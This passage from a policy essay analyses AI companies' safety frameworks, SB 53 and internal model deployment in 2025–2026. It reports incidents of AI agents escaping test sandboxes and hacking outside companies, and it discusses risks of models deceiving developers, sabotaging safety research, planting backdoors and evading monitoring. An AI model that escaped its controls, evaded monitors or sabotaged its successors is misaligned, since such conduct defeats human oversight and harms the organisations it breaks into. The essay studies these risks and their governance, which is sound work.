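Many critics think the measures are too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the six-week pretraining delay. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run will start later but with better methods.

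The 14-day waiting period looks more useful. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The model is speculative and its estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a short restriction on research can matter more than a longer delay to a single training run.

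Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about strategy. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to keep its lead. Lifland thinks the chance of persuading others is high enough to be worth testing, while Amodei appears to think that slowing down at home can make the risks very small.

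Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the idea that Anthropic must stay near the front to improve the industry's standards. Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for other companies copying Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from second place. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that the leading companies' safety standards are still badly inadequate.

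### Does the halt refute the prediction?

The simple version of the prediction was wrong. After deleting its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models because its safeguards were not good enough, which is close to what the old policy would have required. Neither condition in version 3.0 clearly applied, so Anthropic went further than its written policy required. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary and unilateral, and he wrote that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that none had a clear lead.

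How much this reveals about Anthropic's priorities depends on how much the company gave up by halting. Amodei calls the delays costly, but Anthropic has not published how much revenue it expects to lose or which launches it postponed. It also had reasons to act that were unrelated to the classifiers. It had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A disaster involving a new model would be very expensive for a newly listed company. Just before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed.

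Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that the halt was free advertising, because investors were reacting to everything in the essay at once, and to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have welcomed the halt for the same reason that safety advocates did, if they thought it reduced the chance of a catastrophe. When a choice is good for both safety and the share price, we can learn little from it about which the company put first.

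Even so, companies that put revenue first rarely stop selling their newest products voluntarily. If the chance of such a halt is about 20% for a company that puts its commercial position first and 60% for one that puts safety first, the halt cuts the odds that Anthropic puts its commercial position first in this kind of conflict by a factor of three. A reader who put those odds at 1.5:1 after the deletion would now put them at 0.5:1, a probability of 33%. If the postponed models turn out to have been unfinished, the factor should be much closer to 1, and the reader should reverse most of that change.

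The critics could still be right about their deeper fear, which was that Anthropic would not stop for as long as safety required while a rival overtook it. Six weeks is too short to test that, and so far nobody outside Anthropic knows what the classifiers must achieve before releases resume. The old policy would at least have tied the end of a pause to a published standard. Now Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses, and the public will learn most from whether it explains what improved.

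OpenAI's conduct makes the written promise look even less important. OpenAI kept its rule on halting development at the Critical level, yet it responded to Astra with narrower measures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the autumn of 2026, though only OpenAI's framework contained a promise to halt. These cases don't support the idea that deleting such a promise predicts whether a company will stop, but two cases are too few to settle the matter.

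### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

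OpenAI's existing clause in effect lets it do less on safety if others do less. Under an agreed limit, each company would instead hold back because the others were holding back too. If Anthropic was right that the fear of falling behind is what makes pauses impractical, such an agreement would remove the main obstacle.

A limit on all companies would need a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The limit might forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were ready. Perplexity is attractive because it tends to improve steadily and is easy to calculate, whereas tests of dangerous abilities often produce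 the ambiguous results that troubled Anthropic.

Four days later Anthropic published its own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But its co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. That can make a model far better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

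The two companies also have to persuade the others. Amodei wants Congress to do this. He discusses limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and banning the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up. He prefers the ban because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the limits, and doubts that anyone can yet assess safety well enough for the ban to work.

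These proposals help to answer GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was not campaigning for the regulation its own argument required. They also make Anthropic's rationale for version 3.0 more believable, since a company that used competition only as an excuse would have less reason to ask for rules that removed the excuse. But a company risks little by calling for a law before there is a bill to support or oppose. House Democrats had already promised to make AI regulation a priority after winning the November elections, so both companies had reason to propose rules they could accept. Their response will be a stronger test if Congress considers a limit that would hold back a model one of them is ready to sell.

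## Models treated as outside the policy at release

A developer can avoid a safety rule without changing it by deciding that the rule does not apply to the model it is about to release. Three disputes concerned such decisions. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under an "experimental" label, and OpenAI said that one of its safeguard requirements did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

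### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without the system card it usually publishes with a new model. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

The next day OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and promised to keep reporting its findings "with each frontier model release". The framework lists o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but never defines the term. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and it commits OpenAI to publishing results for "major deployments", another term it doesn't define. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. OpenAI could therefore leave out GPT-4.1 without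 contradicting anything it had just written.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. OpenAI's list of past reports supports her. It includes o3-mini, a small model, and GPT-4o. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher on one software engineering test.

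In OpenAI's defence, a model that beats last year's best may still trail this year's. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that neither reached the High threshold in any tracked category. Kahn and Nolan wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold. As a model weaker than o3, it probably had not. This defence is incomplete because system cards also report how often a model gives forbidden answers, and a less capable model can do worse on that measure.

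The omission is stronger evidence of how much OpenAI valued publication than of how much catastrophic risk it would accept, for which it is weak evidence. OpenAI had just described a growing suite of automated tests designed for frequent releases, so a short report would have taken little effort. The company either did not run those tests on GPT-4.1 or did not think the results worth publishing.

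### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

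Google had made three promises about safety reporting. It agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. That October it promised under a G7 code to report its systems' capabilities and limitations. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote make no exception for experimental models, but they also set no deadline in days.

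Google's rule, according to the model card, is to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) describes the practice as publishing reports only for models that Google considers past the experimental stage. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

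Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Kevin Bankston, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the six-page card "meager" and said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until every user had access to the model.

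Releasing a leading model before the tests are complete would put speed ahead of safety, while withholding finished results would only put speed ahead of openness. Google's statement of 2 April supports the second explanation, but Google could have said this whether or not it was true, and the card lacked the detailed results that would have backed it up.

The experimental label was not a good reason to delay a report, because it did not keep the model away from most people. Google placed some limits on use, but anyone could reach the model through its AI Studio, and Google was also offering it widely to American college students. The label described how polished the product was, which has little to do with how dangerous it might be, since an experimental model is as useful as a finished one to someone seeking help with a weapon.

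Google also assigned the labels itself. The April card called the model "Preview". A later edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, renamed that model "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from a new version released in May. The reason is innocent, but if a promise depends on such a label, Google can postpone it at will.

The complaint continued after the model card came out. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The activist group PauseAI published the letter, which had no legal force.

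OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin that spring. Competition probably explains much of this, so Google's delay is weaker evidence of anything peculiar to Google.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

The third dispute concerned safeguards as well as paperwork. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three main hacking tests.

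For a model at this level, the framework requires strong security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI described measures for the first two. For example, it monitored conversations for dangerous requests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access for automated use and created a programme for vetted security professionals.

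The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about the third requirement. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 10 February 2026). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, among other things.

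OpenAI had already answered in the system card, where it wrote in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

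The framework contains evidence for both readings:

| Passage | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The list of safeguards for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. | The critics' |
| The description of the risk, in the column beside it, says that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. | OpenAI's |
| The entry on long-range autonomy suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capability in any tracked category. | OpenAI's, weakly, because for cybersecurity this would add nothing if High capability were enough |
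| "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims that OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. | The critics', because OpenAI would not need this claim if a lack of autonomy removed the requirement |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But ten months earlier, in April 2025, a footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had suggested that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and added that "it's not clear". The post came from outside OpenAI, was highly critical of the company and predated the dispute, so it is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse this release.

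The critics' reading is still better. Readers would look for the requirement in the safeguards column, and the last passage in the table describes a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement. That description makes little sense if a lack of autonomy removes the requirement altogether.

On that reading, OpenAI could have complied by writing a report arguing that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have struggled to make the argument convincing. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also says that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not have been adequate for a report on safeguards for internal deployment.

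Evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

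OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked it. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the model had passed every threshold on the cyber tests and OpenAI saw low rates of misbehaviour in its monitoring. But OpenAI had spent months preparing the cyber safeguards, and had not finished the safeguards it would have needed if it had assumed long-range autonomy.

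### What became of the complaint

SB 53 made the dispute a legal one, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when needed.

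Official attention later shifted to a different incident. In July 2026, an agent running on two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company had not known its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion. They asked OpenAI to stop such tests and cited possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy laws, but did not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

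California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports allegations of deceptive safety claims. The Attorney General's summary describes the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents and does not mention the February complaint, so we cannot tell from the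 suit whether the state accepts the Midas Project's reading of the framework.

If a developer can decide at release what an ambiguous commitment means, a law that requires developers to keep their commitments is much weaker than it looks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

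The July incident is only weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved more capable models and OpenAI had switched off some of their protections for the test. But a model getting past its developer's controls during internal work is close to the danger the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent.

### Interpretation after the fact

When a developer writes an exclusion in advance, it does not know exactly which models the exclusion will help. Readers can object before a release depends on it, and the same wording will bind the developer at later releases. A developer interpreting a rule at release knows which reading will let the release go ahead, so a convenient interpretation then is better evidence of a self-serving motive than the same words would have been a year earlier.

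How strongly a convenient reading suggests that a company hunts for loopholes depends on how often an honest company would read the clause the same way. Suppose that an impartial judge would settle half of all ambiguous clauses in the company's favour, so an honest company picks the convenient reading 50% of the time, and that a company hunting for loopholes picks it 95% of the time. One convenient reading then multiplies the odds of loophole-hunting by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, which raises a reader's estimate of its probability from 50% to about 66%. Three independent convenient readings multiply the odds by about 6.9 and raise the estimate from 50% to about 87%.

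The loophole-hunter picks an inconvenient reading only 5% of the time, so one such case divides by ten the odds that the company is a loophole-hunter, more than cancelling three convenient readings. Outsiders rarely hear about inconvenient readings, because nobody files a complaint when a company reads its own policy strictly. A list of public disputes will therefore make almost any company look evasive.

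OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High was inconvenient for the company and should count as evidence. It should count for much less than a factor of ten, because the model had passed every threshold on OpenAI's own tests and the company had little room to decide otherwise. OpenAI also disclosed the ambiguity before the Midas Project's complaint, when it could have said nothing. Given all this, it seems fair to multiply by about 1.5 the odds that OpenAI favours the convenient reading when a release depends on it, so a reader who starts at 50% would move to 60%.

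Vague drafting makes these cases hard to settle. A framework has to cover models that do not exist yet, and precise wording may turn out to require something pointless or miss something dangerous. Vague wording also gives a company flexibility that can help it through a difficult launch, and the company gives up nothing by including it when it publishes the policy. Honest and calculating drafters can produce the same sentence, so we cannot infer their motives from the wording.

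The company's response to the ambiguity is more informative. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have made it clear. A developer could adopt a similar rule by following the stricter reading until it publishes a correction. OpenAI followed the looser reading and promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions. Six months later, in August, it was still working on a revision. Its interpretation was defensible, but a company that put caution first would probably have delayed large-scale internal use or written the report.

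### Whether the documents now arrive on time

OpenAI's record on system cards has improved since GPT-4.1. It published one for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release, and it published an addendum even for GPT-5.1, an incremental update, with new safety figures that covered emotional reliance. This suggests that OpenAI did not make its treatment of GPT-4.1 a general exemption for lesser models. Since January 2026, though, breaking a published commitment can also bring a fine in California, so publishing on time is now weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without legal pressure.

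In September 2026 the Midas Project complained again, this time that OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI now publishes the familiar report on time but is late with the one on loss of control, the danger at issue in the Codex dispute.

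In 2025, Google set out a rule that it would publish one detailed report per model family, after general availability. If that rule still applies, the same gap could open every time Google offers a powerful model as a preview.

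## Internal use and the split between voluntary and legal documents

A developer may use a model every day without ever selling it. In that case there is no launch to delay and no late system card for critics to object to. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called only Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold. Staff were already using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

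The rules for such a model differ between a company's documents. Since May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had a voluntary safety framework and a separate compliance framework. Breaking a promise in the voluntary framework is embarrassing, but a company can be fined for breaking one in the compliance framework. A company that makes a promise only in the voluntary framework may be reluctant to let a regulator enforce it.

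### Two documents at each company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet published such a plan. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026 it had added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

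The legal document is broader in some ways. For example, the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company's August report left cyberattacks out of its main threats, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone is rarely catastrophic enough.

In its announcement, Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later, the company dropped its promise to pause. The law could not prevent this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic had been praising the law's protection of transparency practices, and it kept those practices. But the law only sets what Anthropic must report, so the company can still change what it does about the results.

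OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed on 28 May 2026. OpenAI designates this document as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code. The company says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently because that framework is meant to advance the science and reflect changing practice.

The new document also changed which promises California can most easily enforce. In its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent of the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards, so it would now be harder to bring a similar complaint.

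The new document came less than four months after the complaint, so the complaint may have prompted it. But OpenAI had a good reason to finish a compliance document by August anyway, because the European Commission was due to gain its power to fine providers that month.

### OpenAI's two texts compared

| Point | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
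| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Models | Frontier models, a term it does not define; no legal computing threshold | Frontier models under California's law and models with "systemic risk" under the EU's |
| Internal use | Safeguards for some High models before large-scale internal use, and for Critical models during development | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |

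The legal document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe under it but would fall well short of the voluntary definition. This difference is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the figures come from SB 53. The statute, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the 50, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and badly injured 200 would therefore meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. The omission may be careless drafting, and the word "including" before OpenAI's figures leaves room for other severe harms.

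The lower figure also has a limited effect. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. If 50 deaths are enough for a catastrophe, a model could contribute to one well before it reached either level. OpenAI added a lower tier, but it doesn't attach particular safeguards to any tier. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and decides for itself what is acceptable.

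California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, as Secure Privacy explains. A model that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations in training and 0.3 × 10^26 in fine-tuning would be covered, but an equally dangerous model that needed only half as much computing would not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can cover the more efficient model, but the trade-off is that it gives OpenAI discretion, which the company used when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

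The row on internal use contains the most significant exclusion. OpenAI's stated scope covers internal use only in some unspecified cases, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 is broader. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the statute requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of circumvention, which makes circumvention only one example. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a weapon would pose a risk from internal use even if the model didn't circumvent oversight.

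Other passages reduce the gap. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm from the development, storage and use of its models, and the company describes how it protects unreleased weights and watches for malicious staff. Internal models therefore have some protection, but it is unclear when OpenAI must assess them.

### Nathan Calvin's claim about Anthropic

Nathan Calvin of Encode made a stronger accusation against Anthropic in October 2026. He said its compliance framework was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contained no binding provisions on internal deployment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

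Taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was breaking the law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that an SB 53 framework must explain a company's risk assessments and safeguards before the company uses a frontier model extensively internally. The law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so Anthropic must follow any procedure for internal models in its framework.

Calvin may have meant that the framework sets no limit on what Anthropic can do with a model internally. The law would allow that, because it requires a developer to describe its approach but does not prescribe one. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with this reading. It mentions sabotage and loss of control, two dangers that arise largely inside the company, but no restriction on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin by defending the framework as necessary for flexibility.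 His reply is closer to a justification than a denial, but it does not prove that the framework sets no limit.

The Responsible Scaling Policy has rules on internal models, though most concern reporting. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must cover an internal model in its next Risk Report if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model poses such risks.

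The 30-day period starts with the determination, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days to learn about a model. If Anthropic began using a model on 1 March, reached its determination on 25 March and published on 24 April, outsiders would learn about the model 54 days after its first use. The reporting rules would not have required Anthropic to stop using it in the meantime.

### Why internal use matters, and what flexibility is worth

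The main danger of internal use is that a model can influence its successors. An AI company may use a model to write training code, generate training data and run the safety tests for the next model. If the first model had harmful goals, it could poison the data, hide a backdoor in the code or make the test results look reassuring. The next model would then start with the same problem and perhaps more access. Anthropic's voluntary policy says that, in the near term, such sabotage is most likely to come from systems used extensively within major AI companies.

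Internal use also removes some protections that come with a release. Customers and independent researchers cannot find faults in a model they cannot use, and filters built for the public product may not apply to staff or contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an eleven-month gap of this kind, which began in May 2025 and which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report.

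Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep the rules flexible. In one of Anthropic's tests, models have to find the causes of problems that its staff had solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. A company loses research time if the rules make it wait to use such a model, and it may help its rivals if it has to describe the model publicly.

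The incentive to use a new model internally before reviewing it grows as models improve. If a model would raise a company's research output by 25%, a company that waits four weeks for a review loses the equivalent of one week of research at the old pace. If the model would double output, the company loses four weeks. Companies therefore lose the most research by delaying the models that most need careful review.

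### What companies do in practice

Anthropic goes further than its legal obligations seem to require. Its August report described a review before internal deployment, and the company's first use of Model 2 was limited and in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mainly of discussions among senior people, and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He argued that if internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should come before it.

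Anthropic also has AI systems check records of its models' internal work for signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to avoid monitoring, and passes the most worrying cases to human researchers. The report acknowledged gaps in this coverage. Those gaps matter because Anthropic had already failed to notice its models hacking three companies during security tests. It found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

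Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused the riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and extended monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. These measures took time or resources, which makes them better evidence of concern than the report's wording.

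OpenAI gave up at least as much in its response. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its own incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. It published a full technical report on 26 August. In the letter, Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it would do the same, and complained that the company had been unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested.

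The OpenAI incident also tested the company's statement in its legal document in May that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outgoing connections. In July an agent broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The statement may still have been accurate, because the model was running in a sandbox, even though the sandbox failed, and "by default" allows exceptions. Moving a safety practice into an enforceable document achieves little if the company can comply with the wording while the protection fails.

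In September 2025, Google DeepMind added internal use to its voluntary framework and announced its manipulation threshold. It already required a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before launching a model that had reached a relevant threshold. It extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that reach its thresholds on automated AI research. The extension is narrower than SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk from internal use in general. However, it requires an argument for safety, while Anthropic's reporting rules require only disclosure.

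Anthropic's firmest limit on internal use is the experimental 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November 2026. The company can end the experiment without amending either of its frameworks, unless it adds the wait to one of them.

### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The incidents of 2026 also drew European regulators' attention. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

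Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market or into service. On this view, if an agent escapes while its developer is testing an unreleased model, the exemption applies however much damage the agent does.

One reply is that, under the act, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the companies whose systems the agents entered were real. But that wording seems to concern planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The other reply is about the purpose of the work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for a research exemption, because it is research for a product. This seems right for a model like Model 2, which staff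 used in their ordinary work, but less clearly right for an isolated safety test.

Even without the exemption, the act may not cover every internal model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says it is an open question whether the act applies to internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says with more confidence that using a system internally in the EU triggers obligations, but American companies may keep their most advanced internal models in the United States.

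Lawmakers wrote the research exemption, so its existence is not evidence of the companies' priorities, but their use of it would be. A company that invoked it to avoid explaining how an agent escaped would be choosing secrecy, since it could have answered voluntarily.

### Liability or priorities

The split between voluntary and legal documents has an innocent explanation. Any competent lawyer would advise a company to keep an enforceable document short, because a regulator can enforce each specific promise but can do very little with a vague one. A company that put safety first would get the same advice, and could follow it while doing much more in practice than the document requires.

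SB 53 supports this explanation because it doesn't reward companies for promising more than it requires. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A $1 million fine would hardly trouble OpenAI or Anthropic, so fear of California's fines alone is a poor explanation for vague drafting. But the EU's maximum fine, 3% of global turnover, would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is enough to make a legal department cautious.

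The same amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure. Companies instead send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. A company whose public framework has little detail may therefore be telling regulators a good deal about its internal models, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

If liability explains the split, a company's voluntary document should be stricter than its legal one. OpenAI's documents fit this. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for some internal models, while the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in unspecified cases. Liability explains Anthropic's documents less well. Fear of fines might explain why its compliance framework doesn't limit internal use, but its voluntary policy also consists mostly of reporting duties. Anthropic seems to want flexibility for its own sake, as Amodei's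 defence suggests.

Liability does not fully excuse OpenAI either. If the company already had a rule for deciding which internal models to assess, it could have stated the rule at little legal risk. If it had no such rule, the phrase "in some cases" reflects a gap in its practice as well as its drafting. Suppose 90% of developers that put the speed of their own research first would have left the clause this vague, and 65% of those that put safety first would have done so on legal advice. The clause would then multiply the odds that OpenAI puts research speed first by about 1.4, raising a reader's estimate from 50% to 58%.

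Anthropic's lack of limits points in the same direction, but its conduct is evidence against that reading. Mowshowitz thought the August report revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to keep its commitments out of regulators' hands. The 14-day wait also gives up some of the research speed that flexible rules protect. Together, these actions roughly cancel the evidence from the documents, so a reader who began at even odds would stay close to them.

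## xAI's numerical thresholds and its conduct

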